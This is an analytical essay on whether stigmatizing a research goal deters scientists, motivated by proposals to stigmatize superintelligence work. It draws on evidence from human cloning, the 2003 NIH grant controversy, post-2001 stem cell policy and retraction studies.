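# Does Stigmatizing a Research Goal Change What Scientists Pursue?

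## What does it mean to stigmatize a research goal, and how could anyone tell whether it worked?

To stigmatize a research goal is to make pursuing it disgraceful, so that scientists who might have taken it up expect to lose their colleagues' respect if they do. The usual example is human reproductive cloning, which means making a baby with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, the media scholar Karpf reviewed the technology magazine *WIRED* for the years that followed and found one writer after another treating a cloned person as a certainty. According to the February 2001 cover, someone would clone a person within twelve months, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it yet.

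When someone asked on the internet forum LessWrong, in *Ask LW*, why no one had cloned a human, one reply asked how many attempts had failed before Dolly the sheep, since disposing of a failed human is very different from disposing of a failed sheep. Others think people chose not to clone humans. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in 2025, the physicist Aguirre (2023) argues that humanity can refuse to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. He points out that humanity has already set limits on other things, including the bioengineering of humans, and writes that armies could probably have raised cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but chose not to. He wants governments to enforce the refusal through legal limits on computing power. Some who share his fear of superintelligence put more weight on shame. They want working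 toward it to be as disgraceful as cloning a child, partly because they think people bend rules more readily than they break taboos.

That hope rests on the claim that disgrace is the reason no cloned children have been born. Checking this requires a fairly exact definition of stigma.

### Stigma and the measures that come with it

Stigma on a research goal is disapproval that marks people as tainted for pursuing it, so that colleagues, funders, journals and friends keep away. It differs from disapproval of misconduct, such as faking data, because it applies to the goal itself. Under a stigma on cloning, a biologist would lose standing for working toward a cloned child even if her work were careful and honest.

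A formal sanction, unlike stigma, is a penalty that an authority imposes, such as prison, a fine, a lost licence or a withdrawn grant. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to imprison developers of superintelligent AI for 20 years, reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years* (Tangermann, 2026), is a formal sanction even if no one thinks less of the developers. A moratorium is a temporary halt to a kind of work, agreed among scientists or ordered by a funder or government. A safety rule tells people how to pursue a goal but leaves the goal itself respectable. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar line between "hard" censorship, where an authority uses its power to keep an idea from spreading, and "soft" censorship, where people use or threaten ostracism and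 damage to reputation.

Stigma, funding limits and legal restrictions usually arrive together. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal money for human cloning research, governments in other countries took similar steps, and American universities already had review boards that could stop an experiment on human subjects. A scientist who stayed away from cloning in 1998 may have feared her colleagues, her funder or her university's lawyers, and she may not have known which fear mattered most. The causes also affect each other, because legislators tend to ban what voters find repugnant, and newcomers to a field learn from the ban what to find repugnant.

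A mistaken belief about the law can stop people from pursuing a technology, even without stigma. Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, an essay on technologies that people delayed or gave up, reports that for centuries nobody in England pursued mechanized sawmills because of a widespread, mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. To isolate the effect of stigma, one has to look at cases where legal and funding restrictions don't apply, such as the months before a law passes, a country that never passed one, or a privately financed team unaffected by a pause in public funding.

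### How disapproval could reach a scientist

If most biologists come to despise a research goal, their disapproval changes laboratory work only if it affects particular scientists' decisions, the earliest of which is the choice of a field. Doctoral students choose their subjects with supervisors who know which ones damage careers. Clark and colleagues describe department heads and mentors who warn against such subjects out of kindness. They also cite a national survey of American faculty in which 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. Young researchers have the most to lose. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (2023) studied scientists who had to withdraw a published paper and found that the less experienced ones often left scientific publishing altogether, especially when the withdrawal drew wide attention.

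A researcher who persists needs money, but grant reviewers can mark down a proposal they find distasteful, and applicants who expect this stop applying. Public money matters a great deal at this stage because, as Karpf stresses, private investors will accept a known risk of failure but mostly avoid research whose feasibility is unknown. Later, when a company could sell the result, investors also have reason to avoid a disgraced product because they could lose customers and damage their reputations.

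The next stage is ethics approval, where disapproval can be hard to see. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ceci and co-workers sent research proposals to ethics boards. The boards more often rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals to test for discrimination against women and minorities. They gave technical-sounding reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them to both versions. Journals can reject finished work in the same way, and a scientist who expects no good journal to publish a result has much less to gain from getting it.

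The need for collaborators may be the tightest constraint on pursuing a stigmatized goal. Karpf criticizes a 1998 *WIRED* story in which a university team clones a child in defiance of the moratorium. He argues that such a team would have to lie to its review board and falsify its annual reports, that the university would fire every member, tenured or not, and that the postdocs would never find another job. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* summarizes work by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi on teams that had to retract a paper. The most eminent 10% of authors lost hardly any citations to their other work, while the rest lost significantly more. An eminent scientist might therefore survive the stigma but fail to recruit staff, who have less protection.

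The last channel is self-respect. A scientist who has come to find the goal repugnant doesn't need to be watched to avoid it. Every other channel depends on somebody finding out about the work, so only self-respect can deter work done in secret. It also has the least evidence behind it, because a scientist who rejects an idea this way doesn't write a proposal that could be counted.

The survey figures come mostly from academics who worry about voicing controversial findings, often about race or sex. They make it plausible that colleagues' disapproval changes what scientists do, but they don't measure how far it could empty a whole field.

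### What scientists do when a goal becomes shameful

People who stigmatize a goal hope that scientists will drop it. Scientists have other options, and each would leave different evidence.

| Outcome | What scientists do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Give up the goal and work on something else | The same people publish on other problems, and work on the old goal falls in every country |
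| Relabelling | Continue much the same work under a less offensive name | Titles and grant summaries change while methods, equipment and staff stay the same |
| Going underground | Continue in secret | Leaks, defectors, odd purchases, or a result too advanced to have no history |
| Offshoring | Move the work to a country where it is legal, funded or less condemned | Papers, patents and researchers appear there as they disappear at home |
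| Defiance | Continue in public and accept the disgrace | Open announcements, and new backers whom the controversy attracted |
| No effect | Carry on at little cost | Hiring, money and output keep to their earlier trend, compared with similar fields |

The simplest measurement is to count the papers in one country that use the condemned name, but this cannot distinguish most of the outcomes in the table. The number will fall whether scientists change goals, relabel their work, hide it or move it abroad. A better count follows methods and people across borders instead of relying on the words authors choose. Several outcomes can also occur together, as when a cautious majority moves on while a few people defy the stigma. Clark and colleagues worry that forbidding credentialed scientists to study a subject may leave it to extremists. They also list "backfire" among the possible results of censorship,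 meaning that the attempt to suppress an idea brings it more attention or legitimacy.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if the evidence points to redirection, with scientists leaving and nobody taking their place, it doesn't establish that stigma drove them out. Every claim that a taboo succeeded assumes something about what would have happened without the stigma, which nobody observes.

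In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy borrows the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's image of rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He guesses that if the history of technology were rerun, the timing, order and details of inventions could be very different, but the major kinds of technology would tend to appear eventually. If he is right, it is often better to ask how many years stigma delayed a technology than whether stigma stopped it. A forty-year delay would be a success by most standards, though until it ended it would look the same as prevention.

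Whenever a goal went unpursued, four explanations other than stigma need checking. The goal may have been too hard. Too few people may have wanted it to justify funding it. A law or a funding rule may have stopped the research, and would have done so even in a profession that felt no disgust. Or a substitute may have come along. Karpf notes that biomedical research moved toward the gene-editing tool CRISPR and gene therapies, which left less reason to care about cloning.

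These rival explanations are hard to rule out because they are not cleanly separate from stigma. Cloning Dolly took 277 tries, and a failure rate that was expensive in sheep would be horrifying in human pregnancies, so the "technical" obstacle to cloning a person is partly a moral one. If disapproval keeps money and talent away for twenty years, the technique will still be difficult, and an observer will wrongly conclude that difficulty was the cause. It is just as easy to blame social attitudes for a decline that had technical causes. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to local taste, since American buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. But the batteries of that time stored little energy for their weight, which would explain the decline on its own.

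The best measurements of taint in science come from retractions, where something close to a counterfactual exists. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens to a small field after a journal withdraws a paper in it. The study covers more than 1,100 retractions in biomedicine and compares about 60,000 related articles by other authors with 110,000 control articles from the same journals and periods. It identifies related articles by subject keywords that professional indexers assign, so authors could not escape the comparison by renaming their topic. After a retraction, citations to the related articles fell by about 6% relative to the controls and did not recover. Fewer new papers appeared in the field, and funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, fell even more sharply.

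When scientists turn away from a field, they may fear for their reputations, or they may have learned that the field was weaker than they had thought. Azoulay and colleagues tested these explanations in two ways. First, among retracted papers whose results were worthless, they compared cases of fraud with cases of honest error. Both kinds of retraction removed the same support from the field, but only the fraud cases clearly hurt related papers, which lost nearly 8% of their citations. Second, they found that scientists in industry, who presumably worry less about academic standing, reacted much less than academics did. Both results suggest that fear for one's reputation played a part. But a reader might reasonably trust a field less after a fraud than after a mistake, and Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) said in an earlier version of the paper that they could not rule out learning.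 The question stayed partly open even with over a thousand retractions and matched controls, and it is harder to answer for cloning, where there is one event and no control.

The historical record is also skewed in two opposite directions, and nobody knows which error is larger. Restraint looks rarer than it was because abandoned projects leave few traces. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them, yet people remember the bombs that exist. He adds that later observers tend to misread the motive, assuming that whoever gave up a project had concluded it would never work. Secrecy makes restraint look more common than it was, because a laboratory that continues undetected is counted as closed.

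### Why the number of capable groups matters

Even a stigma that demonstrably changes minds may not prevent someone from reaching the goal, because one group can be enough. Suppose n groups are able to try, and each has the same chance p of trying in a given year. Each group then has a 1-p chance of holding back. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1-p)^n, so the chance that at least one tries is 1-(1-p)^n.

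In this example, a strong stigma cuts each group's yearly chance from 5% to 0.5%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Capable groups | Yearly chance for each | Chance that someone tries this year | Average wait for an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | about 99% | 1 year |
| 100 | 0.5% | about 39% | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 5% | about 23% | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 0.5% | about 2.5% | 40 years |

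The same tenfold change in attitudes delays the first attempt by an average of about a year and a half with a hundred groups, and more than thirty-five years with five. To lower the yearly chance that any of a hundred groups makes an attempt to the 2.5% in the bottom row, stigma would have to cut each group's chance to about one in 4,000. Where most attempts fail, as with cloning, the first success takes longer than the first attempt.

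The formula is central to the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every agent wants the common good and acts only if the action seems beneficial. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, p is the chance that a given agent's error is large enough to make it look good, and the chance that at least one agent makes that error rises with the number of agents. When the true harm equals one standard deviation of the error, the chance of a mistaken attempt reaches about 50% with four agents. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents hold back more than their own judgment suggests. Stigma could lead people to hold back in the same way even if they haven't read the argument.

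Stigma could also push scientists in the wrong direction. The unilateralist's curse supports caution only where the action really is harmful, and the model also covers the reverse case, in which one mistaken agent can block something good. This can happen to a research project that needs a funder, an ethics board and a journal to agree. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people treat the curse as a flaw in collective action as such, when it mainly affects agents who don't allow for their own fallibility.

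The arithmetic changes because real groups differ from one another and shared causes affect their decisions. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was possible and vowed to tell no one, then changed his mind when war broke out and he feared a German bomb. The war gave other physicists the same reason at the same time. If all the groups always made the same decision, a hundred of them would be no more likely to produce an attempt than one. For a given average chance, differences between groups make an attempt more likely. Suppose a hundred groups have an average yearly chance of 0.5%, but stigma completely deters ninety-nine of them and doesn't affect the last. That group then has a 50% chance of trying, so the chance that anyone tries is also 50%.

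## How do scientists react when their own work comes under attack?

In *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Kempner (2008) asked researchers how they had reacted after critics in Washington singled out their National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants in 2003. Most of the money funded research on sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV. No one singled out lost a grant, so any who changed course because of the attack were reacting to the condemnation and to fear of what might come next.

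### The 2003 attack on NIH grants

In July 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. "Who thinks up this stuff?" he asked. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October, Republican members of Congress asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to justify ten grants, including the five Toomey had targeted, but a committee staffer sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The Republicans apologized and asked the NIH to ignore the list, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on it, and the reviewers judged them all scientifically sound.

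Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers by telephone, for about an hour each, between October 2005 and June 2006. She based a survey on these interviews and sent it to all 162 people the critics had named, and 82 replied.

Of those who replied, 51% said they now kept words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" out of the titles and abstracts of their NIH proposals, and most of them considered the change cosmetic. Most researchers assumed the coalition had found them by searching the NIH's public database for keywords, so this was a sensible precaution, and NIH project officers often recommended it. "I do not study sex workers," one researcher explained, "I study 'women at risk'."

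About a quarter (24%) changed more than their wording, with 7% reframing their studies and 17% dropping or not renewing them. One sexuality researcher who reframed stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples. Those who dropped or didn't renew studies did so because they or their administrators thought the topic had become politically hopeless. Some of these studies may only have been postponed. One interviewee had set aside a proposal about men who have sex with men, intending to pursue it later. It could also be hard to tell rewording from abandonment, since a few project officers suggested changes so large that one researcher thought they amounted to a different project.

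Four of the 82 scientists changed careers. Two left jobs in which they had to fund their salaries with grants and took posts with guaranteed pay, one moved abroad, and one left academic research. A quarter said they had become more likely to look for money outside the NIH, yet all but eight had already applied to the NIH again. They said only federal grants could pay for studies on the scale they wanted.

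About 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to finish the research and publicize it, and several called their place on the list a "badge of honor". But these researchers censored themselves too. Kempner found no difference in tenure, seniority, gender or discipline between them and the researchers who retreated, though her sample may have been too small to reveal one.

More than half of the scientists (55%) thought that the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought that the controversy had hurt their own chances. Kempner attributes the gap to their belief that strategic self-censorship would keep them funded. That belief helps explain why rewording was so popular, since scientists who expect to stay funded by changing a few words have little reason to give up the subject.

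### How far to trust the survey

The respondents described their own conduct two to three years after the event. They had won and lost other grants in the meantime, and a researcher whose proposal failed may have found it easier to blame Congress than the proposal. Nearly half of the people on the list didn't answer. Three of the people Kempner approached refused because they feared that someone would subpoena her data, which suggests that she missed some of the most frightened researchers. Others were eager to take part, perhaps because they were angry, so the bias could run either way. The table shows how much each figure for all 162 researchers could change depending on how the 80 who didn't answer would have responded.

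| Reaction | Of the 82 who replied | Of all 162, if none of the other 80 did this | Of all 162, if all of the other 80 did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words | 51% | 26% | 75% |
| Dropped or did not renew studies | 17% | 9% | 58% |
| Became more committed | about 10% | 5% | 54% |
| Changed careers | 5% | 2% | 52% |

The extremes are implausible, but they show that the percentages are uncertain. The finding that rewording was more common than abandonment is more reliable. For the two to have been equally common, nonrespondents who dropped studies would have to outnumber nonrespondents who reworded proposals by 28.

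The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Scientists drop studies, tailor proposals to funders and change jobs all the time. Kempner counted only the changes that people blamed on the controversy, which assumes they knew their own motives. To find out how much of the 17% was due to the attack, she would have needed to survey similar NIH researchers who weren't on the list. She doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect. Her survey also covers only people who already held NIH grants, so it misses students who chose another subject because of the controversy.

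The attackers in this case were politicians and lobbyists, and the NIH defended every grant, which probably made it easier for scientists to take pride in being on the list. A scientist whose own colleagues found her research disgraceful would have fewer people to share that pride with.

### Later surveys

US scientists and engineers gave similar answers in a survey after January 2025, when the federal government began cancelling grants on subjects it disliked. According to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, over half had reviewed or adjusted key words in their proposals, almost half had reframed topics and more than a third had abandoned some plans. Rewording was still the most common response, but abandonment was about twice as common as among Kempner's respondents. The real danger of losing money may explain the difference, though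 the surveys asked different people different questions.

Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, published in April 2026, covers more people but gives a less reliable estimate. The higher education research organization surveyed American academics in autumn 2025, by which time 21 states had passed laws limiting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Among all respondents, 20% said they had avoided some research topics because of state law or policy, compared with 29% in the states with such laws. The response rate was only 2.98%, so people who felt strongly about the laws could easily dominate the 4,003 responses.

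The differences between groups are more informative than the totals, because a general eagerness to complain should affect all groups. Researchers in education and nursing were roughly twice as likely as social scientists to have avoided topics, while mathematicians were much less likely, as expected if researchers were reacting to laws about particular subjects. But unless more than two-thirds of the respondents worked in the 21 states, some people in the other states also blamed state law for avoiding topics, so the 29% probably includes some who would have said yes anyway. Fewer researchers tried to leave than avoided topics. In the restrictive states, 10% had looked for academic posts in other states and 6% had tried to leave academia. Nationwide, 4% had sought work abroad.

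These surveys concern political and legal pressure. The closest evidence on fear of colleagues comes from Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. In late 2021 they presented 470 professors with ten controversial claims, such as that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. The professors rated their reluctance to share their views in a professional setting at about 40 out of 100 on average, with almost no difference between those with tenure (a permanent post) and those without. They rated their risk of an attack on social media at 64 and of ostracism by peers at 55, but of being fired at only 18. Tenure protects against dismissal, which they feared least, but not against ostracism. If that holds elsewhere, job security wouldn't free scientists from a stigma.

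The same professors expressed little support for punishing colleagues who draw the most taboo conclusions, rating their support for ostracizing them at 15 and for firing them at 6. Clark and colleagues leave open whether the professors overestimated one another's hostility or a small, loud minority was enough to frighten the rest. A stigma may therefore not need majority support to keep people quiet. But the survey measured what professors would say in company, not which studies they gave up, and only about one in ten of those invited took part. Most respondents also opposed discouraging research on any of the ten claims, which makes psychology a poor model for a field that agrees some goal is shameful.

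### Checking what scientists wrote

Unlike these surveys, *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) measures behaviour and has a comparison group. In early 2025, newspapers reported that US agencies were screening documents for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The study uses 28,081 economics working papers, which economists release before journal review, so their dates are close to the time of writing. It compares universities that depend heavily on federal research money with universities that depend on it less. After the newspaper reports, the probability that a paper from a heavily dependent university used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. Comparing the heavily dependent universities with British ones gave a similar result.

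Papers that acknowledged no federal money also contributed to the fall in papers using flagged words, so economists seem to have been cautious even when no grant was directly at stake. Rohner and colleagues found no fall in total output specific to the dependent universities, which suggests that people kept writing papers but changed their content. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, so part of the change may be a real move to other subjects. However, a paper that asked the old question without any flagged word would also count toward the fall, so it is hard to be sure. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors only by their own university, ignoring where their co-authors worked, the estimate shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

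In March 2025, the NIH, which funds medical research, began instructing staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from grants that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 5,461 grants that kept their funding and whose 2024 summaries contained terms the NIH later screened for. Within a year, 39.7% of the summaries had lost every such term, compared with 0.08% the year before.

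The NIH uses software that reads these summaries to calculate how much it spends on each subject. Among continuing projects in its minority health category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. The official totals would therefore suggest that much of this research had ended. Xie and colleagues can't say how much of it changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had lost the name of a group and found that the aims concerning that group had been recast in 49, which could mean that the research had changed or only its description. Kempner had the same problem in 2008, because her respondents' rewording made it impossible to tell from keyword searches whether funding for sex research had fallen.

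Rewording also has limits as a defence. Xie and colleagues found that the NIH's termination rate was 37.8 percentage points higher for grants naming sexual and gender minorities than for other grants, after adjusting for listed terms, institute and type of grant. They infer that officials objected to the population and not to the vocabulary, in which case no edit would satisfy them. Rewording can weaken a proposal too. Norton, an NIH employee quoted in R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*, says that reviewers still judge whether a proposal makes sense, and that proposals without the necessary terms often fail to explain their aims.

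### Where stem cell research went after 2001

The best evidence on whether research moves when it comes under attack comes from work on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated them in 1998, and the work was controversial because obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. He put no limits on private or state money. The decision works as a natural experiment because its details surprised scientists, who had hoped for more.

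*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what would have happened without the policy by comparing stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both were breakthroughs of 1998 with American pioneers, but no politician had restricted RNA interference. The study counts the later papers that cited 16 founding stem cell papers, separating American authors from foreign ones, and does the same for RNA interference. If American researchers fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy is the likely reason.

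American output ran 35–40% below the expected level overall. The shortfall was 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The decline had started in 2001, too early for the August decision to explain all of it. The NIH had stopped considering applications after the change of president, and Furman and colleagues think this uncertainty may also have discouraged scientists.

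Rich institutions recovered best. After 2003, output at the top 25 American universities returned almost to its expected level, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its researchers had to keep this work physically and organizationally separate from anything federally funded. Keeping it separate was a heavy burden elsewhere. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, quoted in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, said he was limiting his effort in the field because the work took time and drew resources from other things.

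Working with foreign collaborators was another way around the restrictions. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell furthest behind. State money mattered later. Furman and colleagues note that New Jersey, the first state to pay out grants, did so in December 2005, after the rebound had begun, so donors and foreign partners probably started the recovery.

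Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a milder conclusion from 1,847 papers on these cells. Americans contributed to 34% of the papers, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. The team found that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. Both studies find an early lag and a later recovery, so they disagree less than their headline results suggest. Vakili and colleagues counted papers over the whole period up to 2010, and the later years, when more papers were published, dominate that total.

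States provided $250 million for the research in 2007. From about that year, publications rose in the states that had funded it early and fell in those that never did. Almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors. Americans chose partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

The effect was larger and lasted longer in countries that restricted the research itself rather than just one source of funding. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, as constrained by law or by cultural norms. Between 1999 and 2010, these countries produced only 11% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of papers on other stem cells. Permissive countries produced 54% and 43%. This fits with scientists in constrained countries moving to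 other work while the field grew abroad, but because the classification mixes law with custom, we can't tell how much effect disapproval had without a ban.

Most of their profession supported the American scientists who worked around the limits. Furman and colleagues expected resistance to be strongest where a field is exciting, other money is available and scientists reject the reasons for the restriction. All three conditions held. If biologists had thought the work disgraceful, Harvard would have found it harder to staff its institute, and Americans would have found fewer foreign colleagues willing to coauthor papers with them.

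## Why has nobody cloned a human being?

American stem cell scientists had their colleagues' support, but anyone who proposed to clone a child had almost none. Cloning is therefore a better test of how much scientists' own disapproval can affect research.

Cloners use a method called nuclear transfer. They remove an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, and fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy. A jolt of electricity starts the egg dividing. The egg must then reset the body cell's DNA to the state it had in an embryo, a step called reprogramming that usually goes wrong. If it works, the cloners can place the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The Roslin Institute's 277 tries produced 29 embryos and one lamb, Dolly. News of her leaked in February 1997, and people began arguing about cloning humans almost at once.

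### Bans on cloning people

President Clinton placed a moratorium on federal money for human cloning within two weeks of the news about Dolly the sheep. Within a year, about a dozen countries had outlawed human cloning or said that an older law already covered it, and the number passed thirty within a few years. The United States never passed a national ban, though some states have their own.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty to ban cloning babies. Hardly any government defended cloning babies, but a group that included the United States wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research too, and the talks failed. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity.

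### People who promised a clone

Richard Seed, a physicist whose biotechnology business had failed, said he would clone a person before any ban could pass. "If I don't do it, someone else will," he wrote in a 1998 *WIRED* essay that Karpf quotes. Greely, a Stanford law professor who specializes in genetics, writes in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that Seed seems to have done nothing about it. He writes that two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, then promised a clone within two years. Both later said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

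The Raëlians are a religious movement whose members believe that aliens created humanity. About three months after the news of Dolly, they founded a company, Clonaid, under the biochemist Brigitte Boisselier. It ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the Food and Drug Administration stopped it, and then moved its operations to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced that a cloned girl, Eve, had been born the day before. By 2004 it claimed to have produced 14 cloned children.

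Clonaid never let outsiders test any of the children, saying it was protecting the families' privacy. The refusal is strong evidence of a hoax, because comparing a child's DNA with that of the person she supposedly copied would have been easy, and a match would have made Clonaid famous. Further evidence is that in 2002 the best laboratories in the world could not keep a cloned human embryo alive for a week.

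### What skilled laboratories could do

Mainstream scientists who cloned human embryos wanted stem cells, which they hoped to turn into tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. To get them, they had to keep the embryo alive for five or six days, until it had about 100 cells. Researchers at Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, first saw cloned human embryos dividing in October 2001, according to their Scientific American article *The First Human Cloned Embryo*. But cloned human and monkey embryos kept dying after a few divisions. In Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* (2010), Robert Lanza, a scientist at the company, said one serious difficulty was getting enough good human eggs to learn with.

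In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2005 he reported 11 more stem cell lines from only 185 eggs. By December 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent.

Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon took much longer. It used more than 15,000 monkey eggs and reported stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007, but it never produced a baby monkey. In 2013 it obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, partly by adding caffeine to the liquid they grew in, and other laboratories soon repeated the result. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy. Popular Science reported in *Scientists Create First Cloned Human Embryo* that his team thought its embryos were unlikely to develop into a person anyway.

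In January 2018, Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues in China announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. About 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. At that rate in humans, each living child would take about forty embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. The two monkeys were also cloned from fetal cells, which are easier to reprogram than the adult cells needed to clone an adult.

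Progress since then has been modest. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, a 2024 paper, reports that a later monkey experiment had a live birth rate of 1.5%. The paper's own contribution was a way to repair defective placentas. The researchers replaced the outer layer of a cloned embryo, which forms the placenta, with that of an ordinary fertilized embryo, and obtained a healthy rhesus monkey. Doing this for a human clone would require destroying a second embryo each time.

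Samiec (2024) reports in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies* that scientists have cloned 25 mammal species, with between 0.1% and 5% of the eggs used resulting in a birth. At those rates, each birth takes between 20 and 1,000 eggs. If each donor gave ten eggs, one cloned child would require between 2 and 100 donors.

In October 2026, two scientists in Chile who had just cloned a polo pony said that cloning humans would not be complicated and that the only limitation was ethical. But *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse* (Castro, 2026) also reports that the cow they cloned in 2008 died at three months of lung and digestive problems. Their confidence seems excessive, since they have cloned livestock, and monkeys have proved much harder to clone. Still, a well-equipped team willing to accept many miscarriages and sick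 infants could probably produce a cloned baby by now.

### Why the promises stopped

Several people promised to clone a human being when it was still impossible. By February 2020, laboratories could clone human embryos and monkeys, but Greely knew of nobody with an announced plan to clone a baby. He called this "a real mystery" and invited readers to solve it.

| Period | What the best laboratories could do | Who publicly promised a clone |
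|---|---|---|
| 1997–2004 | Clone sheep and other animals, while human and monkey embryos died after a few divisions | Seed, Antinori, Zavos, Clonaid |
| 2005–2012 | Get stem cells from cloned monkey embryos, but no baby monkeys | Zavos, until about 2008 |
| 2013–2017 | Get stem cells from cloned human embryos | Nobody Greely knew of |
| 2018–2020 | Clone monkeys, at a high cost in failed pregnancies | Nobody Greely knew of |

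The table suggests separate explanations for why the early announcers went silent and why nobody took their place after 2013. Most of them had gone silent years before the technique worked in human cells, so its success can't have been the reason.

The law explains little of why nobody has cloned a human being. Greely points out that most of the bans came before the announcements of the early 2000s, that the law has barely changed since, and that many countries never passed a ban. Clonaid had already shown that a group could move when regulators intervened. Greely suggests that the three-year prison sentence China gave He Jiankui, who created gene-edited babies, may have frightened other ambitious scientists. But the sentence came at the end of 2019, so it can't explain the years before.

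Danger alone can't explain the timing either, because the danger to the child was greatest when the promises were loudest. But scientists did learn more about the danger. Ian Wilmut, who led the Dolly team, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Dolly the Sheep Led the Way* (2016) that one of his cloned lambs had such bad lungs that it regularly passed out. He said he wouldn't want to be the person who had to apologize to a cloned child. Lanza estimated that about 25% of cloned animals have overt problems, and he compared cloning a person to launching a baby in a rocket with a 50% chance of exploding. These risks would give a competent doctor reason to refuse even if nobody thought cloning shameful. People who only made promises put no child at risk, so the danger gave them no reason to stop promising.

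Stigma, too, was at least as strong in 1998 as in 2013. At first it may have helped the people who announced cloning efforts, because outrage put them in the news. Then Clonaid's untested claims of cloned babies and Hwang's fraud linked the goal to cranks and cheats. Greely writes that Zavos was still talking about his efforts in 2008, but "people stopped listening". Someone who makes claims for attention has little reason to continue once reporters demand proof. This explanation fits the timing of the early silence better than the others, though it relies on a guess about the announcers' motives.

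The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone wants a clone. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews attempts to restrict technologies and concludes that the restrictions on reproductive cloning worked "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". He finds that bans can also work where a technology needs large, visible facilities, or where one authority makes the decisions. Cloning meets neither condition, because it can be done in something like a fertility laboratory and each country sets its own rules. By Sandberg's criteria, then, low demand must be the main reason the restrictions worked.

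He has some support. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist in London, said in 2016 that he had never thought of a good enough reason to clone a person. Greely has since told Live Science, in *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, that he sees no good reason either. He also said that everyone knows from identical twins that clones are different people.

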